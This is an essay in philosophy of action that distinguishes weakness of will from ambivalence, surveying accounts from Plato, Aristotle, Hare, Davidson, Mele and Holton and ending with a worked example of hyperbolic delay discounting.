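# Weakness of Will and Ambivalence: Two Forms of Inner Conflict

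## Two ways of being divided against oneself

A person can be in conflict with herself about what to do in several ways, two of which are easy to confuse. In akrasia (Greek for lack of self-control, and "incontinence" in older translations), she freely and intentionally does one thing while judging that another available option would be better. In ambivalence, she has opposed desires, regards both as her own, and has not settled which side she is on. Philosophers have argued about akrasia since Plato. Philosophers of action have written far less about ambivalence, which a psychiatrist named only in 1910.

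A woman who smokes has weighed her health and the money against the pleasure and the calm, and has concluded that she should stop. After dinner she lights another cigarette. Nobody is making her do it, and she knows what she is doing. If a friend asked her at that moment whether it would be better not to, she would say yes and mean it.

The other case comes from J. S. Swindell's *Ambivalence* (2010), still one of the few papers on the subject. A man wants to raise children, and to raise them well. He also wants to devote himself intensely to his career. He finds neither desire foreign or shameful, and he would like both to have a place in his life. But he knows that acting on either would get in the way of the other, and he cannot decide which to act on or say which would be better.

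Weakness of will and ambivalence may look much alike to an observer. The weak-willed smoker takes out a cigarette, puts it back, and then smokes on the balcony anyway. The ambivalent man lets another year go by without deciding, or accepts a promotion and then tries to get out of it. Either could truthfully say "part of me wants to and part of me doesn't", and either could act and later regret it.

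Swindell holds that the feeling of being torn typically accompanies ambivalence, and not by accident, but that a person can be ambivalent without it. She gives two reasons for not defining ambivalence as this feeling. First, a creature without the feeling, such as an anthropologist from Mars, could still have failed to take a side. Second, people who are resisting temptation or regretting something may feel much as ambivalent people do, so the definition would fail to distinguish them. The first reason will not persuade anyone who already thinks ambivalence is a feeling, since they can deny that the Martian is ambivalent. The second reason is better. The smoker, for example, feels torn even though she has made up her mind, so the definition would count her as ambivalent.

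Regret is a slightly better guide. Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that the akratic person is likely to repent, whereas the self-indulgent person stands by his choice. The smoker repents of not doing what she had concluded she should do. If the man eventually gives himself to his career, he may be sorry too, but perhaps only that he could not have both lives. Swindell distinguishes regret about how one ranked one's desires from regret that one had to rank them at all, and she thinks that people who have come through ambivalence more often feel the second kind. She adds a complication from Greek tragedy. Agamemnon, who sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to save his army, may regret the wrong he did to her without regretting his choice. Regret alone therefore does not show that a person acted against her own conclusion, so one has to ask what she regrets.

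The smoker differs from the man in having reached a conclusion. She has already thought through the merits of smoking, so more thinking is unlikely to help her. More willpower would not help the man because he has not yet decided what to do.

### The vocabulary

A consideration is anything that counts for or against an option in some respect, such as the fact that cigarettes damage the lungs or that a career leaves little time for small children. A person can go against a consideration every day without inner conflict. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), Jimmy picks a chocolate mousse over a bowl of dry cereal although he judges the cereal healthier. His choice isn't odd, because he thinks the mousse is the better dessert overall, health included. The same entry describes Joseph, who does one thing while convinced that another is better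 all things considered. His choice is puzzling enough that one wonders whether the description can be right. The smoker is in Joseph's position. A smoker who thought "this is bad for my lungs, and worth it" would be in Jimmy's, as presumably many smokers are.

Joseph and the smoker both act against their overall conclusion, which philosophers call their "better judgment." The phrase misleads people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it means a judgment about which option is better, not a superior judgment that one ought to have followed. Such a judgment can rest on bad information or prejudice, and it can be wrong. Aristotle gives the example of Neoptolemus, the young soldier in Sophocles' *Philoctetes*. Odysseus talks him into a deception, but he finds lying too painful to go through with it, and Aristotle thinks he deserves praise for giving up the plan. (Whether Neoptolemus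 still thought the deception best when he abandoned it is open to argument; if he did not, he had merely changed his mind.) So when we say that the smoker's better judgment is to stop, we are reporting what she thinks, not whether she is right.

The smoker must also hold this judgment while she acts. Tappolet's encyclopedia article *Weakness of Will* makes this requirement explicit, since without it every change of mind would count as akrasia. If she has come to think, by the time she strikes the match, that one more cigarette would be best tonight, she is acting on her judgment, not against it.

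The man in Swindell's example may have more considerations in mind than the smoker does, and may have gone over them more carefully, but he lacks the judgment that would bring them together. Donald Davidson, whose 1970 essay shaped the modern debate, based his analysis of akrasia on a gap between weighing up the reasons and drawing an unqualified conclusion from them. The man has not even reached an overall weighing. We can call what he lacks a "verdict", meaning a settled answer, held by the person herself, to the question of what to do. A better judgment is the main kind of verdict.

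To intend to do something is to be committed to doing it, and a person can judge an option best without having that commitment. The smoker may think she should stop without ever planning to. When she lights the cigarette, she does intend to smoke it, so nobody would call the act an accident. A person can also form an intention before reaching a judgment. Suppose the man's employer wants an answer by Friday about a post abroad, and he signs. He now intends to go, but he may be no closer to thinking that a career is the better life for him. A resolution is a special sort of intention that a person forms in order to resist inclinations she expects to feel later. Richard Holton uses "weakness of will" only for the unreasonable abandoning of resolutions, while most philosophers have used it for akrasia, so the phrase is ambiguous unless the writer says which is meant.

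The remaining terms come from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". First-order desires are desires for things such as a cigarette, a child or a promotion. When people reflect on these desires and want to have them or be rid of them, they form second-order desires. Frankfurt's example was an addict who hates his addiction. Swindell's is a smoker trying to quit, who wants the cigarette but does not want to want it.

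Identification means taking a desire as one's own. According to Swindell's survey of Frankfurt's writings, it covers attitudes ranging from consenting to a desire in "weary resignation", without being proud of it, to finding it unthinkable to be without it. The opposite is treating a desire as an "outlaw". A person who does this is disturbed by the desire, feels like a bystander to it, and refuses to count it among her reasons, however strong it is. Swindell describes the smoker as treating her craving in this way. The man identifies with both of his desires, so he cannot end the conflict by disowning one of them. This also distinguishes his conflict from the everyday one between wanting steak and wanting a vegetarian dinner, which need not involve any division over which desire one wants to be moved by. Frankfurt located ambivalence in a conflict at that higher level.

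It would be neat if akratic people always acted on outlaw desires and ambivalent people were always caught between desires of their own. They do not divide so neatly. Swindell imagines someone who has no quarrel with her fondness for ice cream as a dinner, but who had it last night, is trying to be healthier, and this evening wants the desire for health to decide. If she eats the ice cream she has gone against herself, though she did so on a desire she identifies with. The running case can change in the same way. A smoker might love smoking, think of it as part of who she is, and still conclude that she should stop. What makes her akratic is that she holds this conclusion and smokes anyway. (Swindell speaks of the desire a person wants to be effective, where most writers on akrasia speak of what she judges better. The two usually go together, but someone could judge one thing best and want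 to be moved by something else.)

### Where the two ideas come from

The puzzle about akrasia begins in Plato's *Protagoras* (in W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation), where Socrates denies that it happens. He describes the common belief that passion, pleasure or fear can drag knowledge about like a slave, so that many people who know what is best, and are able to do it, do something else because pleasure overcame them. Against this, he first secures agreement that "good" and "pleasant" come to the same thing once later consequences are counted, as do "bad" and "painful". He then replaces "pleasure" with "the good" in the popular explanation, which now says that a man does what is bad, knowing that it is bad, because the good overcame him. Socrates thinks anyone would laugh at this. "Overcame" can now mean only that the man took a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good. Socrates answers that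 he did so because he measured badly, since pleasures and pains, like other things, look larger when they are near. He concludes that what people call yielding to pleasure is ignorance, and that no one who knows, or even thinks, that a better course is open to him will carry on with the one he is on.

If that is right, the smoker as described does not exist. Because the cigarette is near, its pleasure looks greater to her than it is, and when she lights it she thinks smoking is the better option, even if she thought otherwise earlier. She would be acting on her own mistaken judgment. But the argument depends heavily on equating the good with the pleasant, as Socrates acknowledges when he invites his imagined opponents to withdraw that premise if they can name any other good. Someone who does withdraw it can say without absurdity that the smoker chose what was pleasant over what she thought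 better. Scholars still dispute what Plato himself was committed to here, and Sarah Stroud and Larisa Svirsky, in their notes to the Stanford entry, cite contributions from as late as 2023.

Aristotle replied that Socrates' theory plainly conflicts with experience. He pointed out that the akratic man does not think the act good until passion takes hold of him. He also drew a still useful contrast between the akratic and the profligate. The profligate chases the pleasure of the moment by choice, because he thinks one always should, while the akratic does not think so but chases it anyway. Yet Aristotle moved partway back towards Socrates when he explained how this is possible. He suggested that a man in the grip of passion has his knowledge only as someone asleep, mad or drunk has it. He can repeat the right words, as a drunk can recite the verses of Empedocles, without their meaning much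 to him at the time. If this is correct, a smoker who says "I know I shouldn't" as she strikes the match does not thereby prove that she fully holds that judgment. That may be true of some smokers, but it is hard to believe of all of them, particularly those who are calm when they light up.

Aristotle mentions people who have reached no conclusion only in passing. He argues that if a weak belief opposes a man's desire, as when he is in doubt, we pardon him for not sticking to the belief. Since we do not pardon akrasia, it must be something different.

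The word "ambivalence" came much later, from psychiatry. According to Victor Souffir's encyclopedia entry *Ambivalence*, the Zurich psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler presented the idea at a meeting of Swiss psychiatrists in Berne on 26 and 27 November 1910. He was trying to understand patients with schizophrenia, some of whom refused whatever anyone asked of them, or reached for food they wanted and stopped with it halfway to the mouth. Bleuler (1912), in *The Theory of Schizophrenic Negativism*, defined three varieties of ambivalence: attaching positive and negative feelings to the same idea, willing and not willing the same action at once, and thinking a thought together with its negation. One of his patients loved her husband for his good qualities and hated him for his bad ones, and held each attitude as though the other did not exist. Bleuler wrote that healthy people have mixed feelings too,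 but they combine the pro and the con, as a physicist combines two opposing forces, and the stronger impulse determines the result. Freud soon adopted the word, mostly to describe love and hate towards the same person.

By Bleuler's definition the smoker is ambivalent too, since she both likes and loathes her cigarettes, and ordinary speakers would probably agree. In the philosophers' narrower sense, a person is ambivalent only if she has not settled where she stands. The comparison with forces shows why the narrower sense is useful. When the smoker lights up, her stronger impulse may well have determined what she does, but she is still acting against her own conclusion. A conclusion about what to do differs from the sum of one's impulses, so a theory that covers only impulses cannot account for the difference between her and the man.

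That difference seems to matter for other people as well. A friend who moves the cigarettes out of the smoker's reach can appeal to the smoker's own view of what she should do. If the friend presses the man to have children, she cannot appeal to his conclusion, because he has none, and she seems only to be adding her own opinion to one side. Whether this contrast holds up depends on how someone can act against a judgment while still holding it, and on how anyone could tell that the man has reached no conclusion rather than kept one to himself. It also depends on what respecting a person's own view requires when she is acting against it or has yet to form one.

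## Acting against one's own conclusion

A smoker who lights a cigarette while judging that she should not is puzzling only because judgment and action seem to be specially connected. People usually work out what would be best in order to decide what to do, so it is odd when someone reaches a conclusion and then does something else. A theory of this connection should make it strong enough to explain why her action is odd, but not so strong that it implies no such smoker exists.

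### Hare's argument that it never happens

R. M. Hare, an Oxford moral philosopher, held that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something now will do it if she can. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument from his books of 1952 and 1963, judgments about what one ought to do are meant to guide conduct, and a judgment can do this only if an answer to the question "What shall I do?" follows from it. The answer has to be a command to oneself, in the form "Let me do this", because no description of the world answers the question. So "I ought to put the cigarette down" entails "Let me put the cigarette down", and whoever sincerely accepts the first must accept the second. Hare then claimed, as a tautology, that nobody sincerely accepts a command to herself without carrying it out, provided that the time has come and she is physically and psychologically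 able. It follows that a smoker who could refrain, and doesn't, does not sincerely judge that she ought to.

Hare knew that people often say they are doing what they ought not to do, and he explained such cases in two ways. Some of these people cannot do otherwise. His example was Medea, who kills her own children in Euripides' play and whom he took to be helpless against her emotions. Others could do otherwise but use "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense. A smoker who says "I know I ought to stop" in this sense means that most people, or the people whose opinions carry weight, would say she ought to stop, and she makes no such judgment herself.

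Both kinds of case surely occur, but it is hard to believe that they cover everything. J. L. Austin, another Oxford philosopher, imagined a college dinner where an ice-cream bombe is served with one segment for each diner. He is very fond of ice cream and takes two segments, without losing control of himself. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse", he wrote. That is a good reply to the claim that such people cannot help themselves. It does not answer the point about inverted commas, because Austin leaves open whether he is going against his own principles or only doing something he thinks the others would disapprove of.

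To meet that point, one needs a case in which the judgment is clearly the person's own and still in force. Sergio Tenenbaum offers one in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, after raising a doubt much like Hare's. He asks why we should trust what people say about their judgments over what they do, since they may be deceiving themselves, or may change their minds for the length of one drink and regret it afterwards. He imagines a divorce lawyer whose famous client has told him risqué stories about her marriage. The lawyer knows that repeating them would be unfair to her and could end his career, and he has often resisted the temptation. One evening, at a party where everyone is gossiping, he tells one. He immediately regrets it and thinks he has been extremely stupid.

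If the lawyer briefly changed his mind, he gave up a well-founded judgment for reasons he could easily see were bad, then took it back a minute later, having learned nothing new either time. That is at least as irrational as acting against his judgment, and it is a more complicated explanation. This argument supports the simpler explanation but doesn't prove it, and Tenenbaum notes that it depends partly on the person having formed the judgment for good reasons and held it steadily. It therefore applies to a smoker who has wanted to stop for ten years and has paid for two courses to help him, but not to one who decides to stop every week and changes his mind two days later.

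If the lawyer is possible, Hare's argument must contain a mistake. Hare thought that anyone who rejected his conclusion would have to deny that these judgments guide conduct at all. Going against one's better judgment would then be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest in the area and picking up another. Few philosophers want to say that. Michael Bratman, an American philosopher of action, pointed out that thinking about what would be best would then bear on our decisions no more closely than thinking about what would be chic, which matters only to people who happen to care about chic. But these judgments might have the function of guiding conduct and sometimes fail at it, just as a smoke alarm that fails to go off in a fire is still a smoke alarm. Hare excludes this possibility only because he assumes that people who sincerely make such a judgment always act on it if they can.

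### Davidson's three kinds of judgment

Donald Davidson wanted to keep a close connection between judgment and action and still leave room for akrasia, which he called incontinence. According to his 1970 essay, a person acts incontinently in doing one thing, b, when

- she does b intentionally,
- she believes that she could do something else, a, instead, and
- she judges that, all things considered, a would be better than b.

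Requiring her to act intentionally excludes accidents. The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry give the example of someone who decides not to turn on the light while checking on a sleeping baby, then sneezes and hits the switch. Davidson also requires her to believe that she has an alternative, seemingly to ensure that she acts freely. The definition does not mention passion or morality, and Davidson thought that philosophers had gone wrong by tying akrasia to them. In his own example, he has just got comfortable in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, one night will do little harm, and getting up may spoil his sleep. He judges that it would be better to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes his teeth anyway.

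Davidson was certain that people act like this, although he granted that nobody could prove it. He also found two principles compelling that seem to make it impossible:

- P1: If someone wants to do a more than b, and thinks herself free to do either, she will do a if she intentionally does one of the two.
- P2: If someone judges a better than b, she wants to do a more than b.

The smoker judges that refraining is better than smoking, so by P2 she wants to refrain more than she wants to smoke. She also believes she is free to do either, so by P1 she will refrain if she intentionally does one or the other. Yet she smokes intentionally.

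Davidson's way out depends on the words "all things considered", which appear in his definition but not in P2. He thought that they mark a different kind of judgment. The smoker's deliberation starts from single reasons. Smoking damages her lungs, which counts in favour of refraining, but it would also calm her, which counts in favour of smoking. If each reason on its own entitled her to an overall conclusion, she would have to conclude both that refraining is better than smoking and that smoking is better than refraining. That is a contradiction, whereas seeing reasons on both sides is perfectly consistent. So Davidson treated each of these thoughts as relating a comparison to a reason for it. He called them *prima facie* judgments and wrote "pf" for the relation. If all goes well, the smoker's thinking will include judgments of three forms:

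1. pf(refraining is better than smoking, the damage to her lungs)
2. pf(refraining is better than smoking, everything she considers relevant)
3. Refraining is better than smoking.

Line 1 covers one reason, and she will have others, some of them favouring the cigarette. In line 2 she has weighed them all together, which is what Davidson meant by judging "all things considered". But line 2 has the same form as line 1, since it still compares the options in light of certain considerations. She concludes outright that refraining is better only in line 3, which Davidson called an unconditional or "all-out" judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her at line 2 to the detective Hercule Poirot when he thinks the evidence he has seen points on balance to Colonel Mustard. He has not yet concluded that Mustard did it, and he may want more evidence before he does.

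P1 and P2 concern all-out judgments, so together they rule out only smoking against line 3. Davidson's akratic smoker reaches line 2 but not line 3. In a 1978 essay, Davidson identified intentions with all-out judgments. As the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explain, it follows that in smoking intentionally, the smoker judges all-out that smoking is better. She therefore holds both that everything she has considered favours refraining and that smoking is better, so it is doubtful that she has a full verdict against smoking.

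These two judgments do not contradict each other. Poirot would not contradict himself either if he granted that the evidence pointed to Mustard and then concluded that the butler did it, but he would be reasoning badly, and so is she. Davidson calls the rule she breaks the principle of continence: "perform the action judged best on the basis of all available relevant reasons". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that this is stronger than he needs, since a rule against doing the alternative to that action would be enough to fault her.

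The smoker has a reason to smoke, which is that it calms her. But in her own view she has no reason to smoke *rather than* refrain, because she has already taken the calm into account and found that other things outweigh it. She therefore cannot say why she is smoking when she thinks it better not to. Davidson thought that a person in this position must find "something essentially surd" in her own behaviour, meaning something that makes no sense even to her. He thought this was true of every akratic act, but Nomy Arpaly and others have since argued that some akratic acts are rational, because the judgment they go against is a bad one.

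### Sam, and desires stronger than their objects deserve

Bratman tested Davidson's solution with the example of a man called Sam. Sam is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine, although he has to be up early with a clear head. A friend stops by and asks how he can have thought it best to drink when his reasons for abstaining are clearly stronger. Sam replies that he isn't that stupid. He thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway.

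Sam seems to have concluded outright that abstaining is better, unlike Poirot, who is still waiting for more evidence. P1 and P2 do not allow Sam to drink while holding that conclusion. Davidson could answer that "it would be best to abstain" might express either an all-out judgment or one relative to Sam's reasons. That is true, but the only evidence for the relative reading is that Sam is drinking, and this is evidence only if one already accepts P1 and P2. Davidson would be inferring Sam's judgment from his conduct, much as Hare did. Davidson never insisted on the exact wording of the two principles, so he may have had some room to weaken them. The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry nevertheless conclude that he very probably did think it impossible to act against an all-out judgment.

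If Sam is possible, P1 and P2 cannot both be true. Alfred Mele offers an explanation of how they could fail. He holds that how strongly a desire moves a person can differ from how highly she values what she desires, so "wants more" in Davidson's principles is ambiguous. If it means "values more", P2 is hard to deny, but P1 is false, because people do not always do what they value most. If it means "is more strongly inclined towards", P1 is plausible, but P2 is false. The two principles rule out Sam only if the phrase means the same thing in both, and neither meaning makes both principles true.

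One source of the mismatch is how close a reward is. Mele argues that an immediate reward can motivate people out of proportion to how much they value it on reflection. The smoker already has the cigarette in her hand, while the benefit to her lungs of not smoking is years away. The philosopher Michael Stocker adds that mood, energy and interest affect how strongly people's evaluations motivate them. Sam, for example, can see that an early night would be best, but in his present state this may do little to get him to bed.

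Delay discounting, a theory from economics and psychology, explains how the nearness of a reward can change people's preferences, but it does not by itself explain akrasia. Nora Heinzelmann sets it out in the Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, a roundtable of philosophers. According to the theory, people usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, at rates that differ between rewards. A woman who in the afternoon prefers a good night's sleep to dessert may therefore prefer the dessert when the waiter arrives. But the theory takes it as an axiom that people choose what they most prefer and value at the time. As Heinzelmann acknowledges, it cannot easily describe a woman who orders the dessert while sincerely judging that the sleep would be better. To explain akrasia, one has to add Mele's gap between valuing something and being moved by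 it.

Julia Haas, in the same Brains Blog roundtable, tries to explain how such a gap might arise. Drawing on research into reinforcement learning, she describes three partly independent systems that can select an action: hardwired reactions of approach and withdrawal, habits, and deliberation. Control goes to the system whose predictions are likely to be most accurate in that sort of situation, which need not be the one that predicts the best outcome. Brushing one's teeth at bedtime is almost always worthwhile, so habit gets Davidson out of bed even on the one night when he has deliberated and concluded that it would be better to stay there. Her account of Austin is less convincing. She suggests that the bombe is so appealing that he stops considering the alternatives to eating it. If so, it is unclear whether he still judges, while helping himself, that an alternative would be better, and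 without that judgment he is not akratic.

An account can also loosen the connection between judgment and motivation too much. If the two were separate, the smoker would be no more puzzling than the person who picks up the less round stone. Tappolet points to a weaker principle from Michael Smith's work of the 1990s that avoids this problem. It holds that a person is either motivated to act on her better judgment or practically irrational. This makes the connection a standard that people can fall short of, so akrasia is possible but still a failure.

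### Weakness or compulsion

If a craving moved the smoker to light up despite everything she thought, perhaps it overpowered her, and Hare was right that such people cannot help themselves. Sarah Buss and Tenenbaum have pressed this worry against accounts like Mele's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates it with someone who is horrified at the idea of doing something but finds herself doing it anyway. The desire seems to her an alien force, and it is hard to see in what sense she acts freely.

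Gary Watson had already argued in 1977, as Tappolet reports, that people can act intentionally, but not freely, against their better judgment. Suppose that the smoker could have resisted. If she chose not to, Watson thought, she has changed her mind about what is best, and she is reckless rather than weak. If she made too little effort because she thought the effort not worth making, she has again changed her mind. If she misjudged how much effort it would take, she has made a mistake, which is a different fault from akrasia. Watson concluded that the weak-willed person, like the compulsive one, is unable to resist.

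He still distinguished the two. The weak-willed person could have resisted with normal self-control, which she has failed to develop or maintain, whereas normal self-control is no use against a compulsive desire. We can therefore blame the weak-willed person but not the compulsive one. But this means blaming her for neglecting her self-control, which, as Tappolet observes, looks like a separate failing. The divorce lawyer's client would presumably blame him for telling the story, not for having let his self-control slip over the years.

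Watson's argument also assumes that a person who chooses not to resist has changed her judgment. Anyone who finds Sam believable will reject that, since Sam seems to have chosen to go on drinking without changing his mind about anything. Mele's book *Backsliding* (2012) describes a similar figure, Jack, who freely and intentionally acts against his view of what would be best, without having learned anything new or revised that view. Mele defends calling Jack weak-willed against Holton's narrower use of the term. Rejecting the assumption blocks Watson's conclusion but does not answer his question of why the person did not resist.

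Michael Smith argued in 2003 that the weak-willed person has the capacity to bring her desires into line with her judgment but fails to exercise it, whereas the compulsive person lacks the capacity. Tappolet asks what, then, explains the failure to exercise it. Nearness, tiredness or low mood might explain it without showing that the person was unable to succeed. A pianist may fumble a difficult passage because she is tired, even though she is able to play it. A craving can presumably become strong enough to remove the capacity, but we cannot use Smith's distinction to determine exactly how strong it must be.

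August Gorman, in *What is the Difference Between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?*, distinguishes weak-willed from compulsive acts by the person's aim in acting rather than by whether she could have resisted. Gorman calls an act weak-willed if the person, reflecting at that moment, would give at least some weight to acting on the desire for some purpose other than getting rid of it, and if this is suitably connected with why she acted. A student who goes to a party when she most wants to study is weak-willed, because she also wants, to some degree, to be at the party. In a compulsive act, the sheer force of the desire moves the person, or she acts only to make it go away. Gorman's example is someone with Tourette syndrome who utters a slur to relieve the urge, with no hostility towards the people it insults.

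This test has some awkward results. A drinker with an overwhelming urge who also has a very slight desire to relax counts as weak-willed, while someone who gives in to an easily resistible itch counts as acting compulsively. Gorman accepts both results and suggests that weak-willed acts can be more or less compulsive, depending on the mixture of motives. The test also complicates the case of Swindell's smoker, who treats her craving as an outlaw. If she sees nothing good in smoking and lights up only to stop the craving, she is compulsive by Gorman's standard. She is weak-willed only if she would still give some weight to the pleasure or the calm. That may be hard to establish, because a heavy smoker's calm may be largely relief from the craving.

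### Abandoning one's post

In *Feeling Like It* (2021), Tamar Schapiro argues that the weak-willed person gives up her role as deliberator, rather than making a "mistake within practical deliberation". She thinks the tradition has put the failure in the wrong place. In Davidson's account, for example, the smoker reasons badly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains the picture behind this, which Schapiro takes from Kant. When someone feels like doing something, an instinctive part of her that Schapiro calls her "inner animal" responds to the situation before she has decided anything. The smoker, for example, sees the packet and wants to smoke. It is then up to her to decide what to make of that inclination and to take responsibility for her decision. But she can also take what Schapiro calls the low road and let the inner animal determine what she does. She then acts on no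 principle, not even a bad one, and arguably does not act at all. Schapiro regards this as bad faith, because nobody can become merely an animal, and the smoker remains free to decide throughout.

This suggests a reply to Watson, who supposed that a smoker able to resist must either have chosen not to resist or have made too little effort. On Schapiro's view, she avoided making a choice. That seems right for someone who finishes a packet of biscuits while taking care not to think about it, but less so for people who give in calmly. Austin takes his second segment with finesse, and the lawyer has to tell his story well enough to amuse a party. Both seem fully in control. And if a weak-willed person hardly acts at all, it is not clear that she meets Davidson's requirement that she act intentionally.

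*Receptivity and the Will* (2009) gives a nearly opposite diagnosis, in which a rational person is receptive to her own judgment and trusts it to move her, while the akratic person irrationally mistrusts herself. On this view, the akratic person should have let the conclusion she had already reached take effect, whereas Schapiro's smoker should have gone on deciding. This seems closer to the truth about someone who settled the question years ago and has nothing left to decide. But "mistrust" is a strange word for Sam, who has no doubt that he is right about the wine.

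## Weakness of will as a broken resolution

Suppose that Sam had resolved that afternoon to leave the wine alone. On the accounts discussed so far, the resolution makes no difference to whether he is weak-willed, because he is drinking against his judgment either way. Richard Holton, a British philosopher, argued in 1999 that people are weak-willed when they give up a resolution too readily, and that whether they also act against their judgment is a separate question. He first claimed that this is what ordinary speakers mean by "weakness of will". Holton and May (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, withdrew that claim but kept the distinction between acting against one's judgment and breaking a resolution. These are different failures, and a person can commit either without the other.

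### What a resolution is

At lunchtime, a man judges that it would be best to spend the evening working. He also wants to work more than he wants to do anything else, but he expects to feel differently by eight o'clock. Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, uses a case like this to explain why people make resolutions. As Bratman had argued, any intention lets people stop deliberating about what to do and plan around their decision. But this man also wants his decision to hold when he no longer feels like carrying it out, so he makes a resolution, an intention formed partly to withstand the desires he expects to have later.

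In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Holton described a resolution as a pair of intentions. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, interprets this to mean that a smoker who resolves to quit intends not to have any more cigarettes and has a second-order intention not to reconsider the first.

Holton defines weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to the very inclinations that the person made it to withstand. He added the requirement about inclinations after the philosopher Alison McIntyre pointed out that it matters which desire leads the person to revise the resolution. Suppose that a man who has resolved to resist his cravings for tobacco accepts a cigar he doesn't crave, because refusing would hurt his host's feelings. Even if accepting it is unreasonable, he has not shown weakness of will, because he did not give in to a craving.

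### How the two failures come apart

Holton's main example is a man who is convinced that all the arguments favour giving up meat but goes on eating it. In one version, he has repeatedly vowed to stop, and each time he has given in to a rare steak. In the other, he admits that he is being inconsistent but says that he has never intended to stop and never will. Both men are akratic, but Holton thinks we would call only the first one weak-willed. There is something odd, and even culpable, about the second man, but he hasn't broken a resolution because he never made one.

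Hare would have said that the second man does not really hold the judgment. That is a fair suspicion if he merely agrees with vegetarians at dinner parties, but it is less plausible if he also gives money to campaigns against slaughterhouses and feels uneasy whenever he passes one.

A person can also break a resolution without being akratic. A smoker resolves on New Year's Eve to quit. On 9 January, after a dreadful day at work, she comes to think that this was a bad week to quit and that a cigarette now would be best, so she lights one. She isn't akratic, because she is acting on her present judgment. But she has given up her resolution because of the kind of craving it was meant to overcome. Holton thinks temptation normally works this way, by "corrupting one's judgement", and he calls the change "judgment shift".

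Holton makes an exception for addiction. According to Ginet's review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, he cites empirical evidence that addicts often break their resolutions to stop while still judging that they should. Such addicts are both akratic and weak-willed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Nick Heather (2016) also thinks that addicts typically fail in both ways.

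Cohen and Handfield, in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, discuss a stranger case from Frank Jackson's 1984 work. Rosemary is pregnant and does not want the baby. She judges, given her religious and moral convictions, that she should not have an abortion, but she decides to have one anyway. At the clinic she loses her nerve, mostly from fear of the pain, and gives up the plan. She ends up doing what she judges best, but Cohen and Handfield hold that she has been weak-willed twice, first in deciding against her judgment and then in abandoning her decision. She deserves no credit for acting in line with her judgment, since her fear would have stopped her whatever she had judged.

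They conclude that the capacity Michael Smith appealed to, bringing one's desires into line with one's judgment, is not enough. They add resolve, the capacity to maintain an intention once one has formed it. Rosemary fails to exercise resolve at the clinic. If she had exercised it and gone through with the operation, she would have been both resolute and akratic. Yao argues in *Strong-willed Akrasia* that philosophers have neglected this possibility, even those who agree with Holton that weakness of will is not akrasia.

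People can make resolutions without a better judgment. Ginet reports Holton's view that we often choose without judging our choice to be the best one, because we are indifferent, think the options cannot be compared, or have no time to work it out. The man torn between children and a career could therefore resolve to take the post abroad and to ignore the doubts he expects to have at the airport. If he turned back because of those doubts, he might be weak-willed in Holton's sense, but he could not be akratic, since he never concluded that going was better.

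### Changing one's mind, and being capricious

A person can drop an intention without being weak-willed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of someone who intends to run five miles tomorrow evening but breaks a leg in the morning, which is an excellent reason to give up the run. She would have been weak-willed if she had planned the run to overcome her usual evening lethargy and then stayed at home because she felt lethargic.

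Caprice is a different fault from weakness of will. In Holton's view, someone who intends to eat at one restaurant and switches to another on a whim is capricious but has not broken a resolution. Whether a change of mind is caprice or weakness of will does not depend on the stakes. Cohen and Handfield imagine a diner who finds it hard to choose, settles on the salmon, and knows that he will want to change his order when he sees other people's dishes go by. He needs resolve to stick to the salmon, and if he keeps calling the waiter back, they count this as a form of weakness of will. His case differs from caprice because he foresaw the temptation and decided in spite of it.

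People also give up resolutions because their beliefs have changed. Holton allows that someone is not weak-willed if she drops a resolution because she has become convinced that it rested on a false premise, even if it was unreasonable of her to be convinced. For example, a smoker is gullible rather than weak-willed if she gives up her resolution to quit because she believes a bad article claiming that cigarettes are harmless. But if she believes the article because she wants a cigarette, she is rationalising, and Holton counts her as weak-willed. It may be hard for her to tell whether she is rationalising.

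Some resolutions are foolish from the start. Holton imagines resolving to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, then finding after one day that the thirst is far worse than he expected. He would not be weak-willed if he drank, and if he persisted he would only be stubborn. This seems right, but it makes weakness of will in Holton's sense harder to identify than akrasia. To identify akrasia, we need to know what someone judges and what she is freely and intentionally doing, whereas for Holton's weakness of will we must also decide whether she should have kept her resolution. Holton does not offer a complete account of when people should.

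### Judgment shift and the discounting curve

The smoker learned nothing new about cigarettes between New Year's Eve and 9 January. Delay discounting, which explained why a dessert may win out once the waiter arrives, may explain her change of heart too. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued that the discounting is "hyperbolic", which means that a reward's value to us climbs steeply as it gets close. The usual formula is

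V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the value a reward will have when it arrives, D is the delay until then, V is its value to the person now, and k measures how impatient she is.

Suppose someone with k = 0.2 per day can have either a reward worth 60 on day 10 or a reward worth 100 on day 15. On day 0, the smaller reward is worth 60 / (1 + 2) = 20 to her and the larger one 100 / (1 + 3) = 25, so she prefers to wait for the larger one. On day 10, she can have the smaller reward at once, so she values it at the full 60, while the larger reward is still five days away and worth 100 / (1 + 1) = 50 to her.

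| Day | Value of 60 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 25 |
| 7.5 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 60 | 50 |

Her preference reverses at day 7.5, when both rewards are worth 40 to her. After ten days, the smaller reward has tripled in value because its denominator has fallen from 3 to 1, while the larger one has only doubled because its denominator has fallen from 4 to 2.

This would not happen if she discounted at a constant rate. Suppose each day of delay took 5 per cent off a reward's value. The rewards would then be worth about 36 and 46 on day 0, and 60 and about 77 on day 10. Both values would have grown in the same proportion, so she would still prefer to wait.

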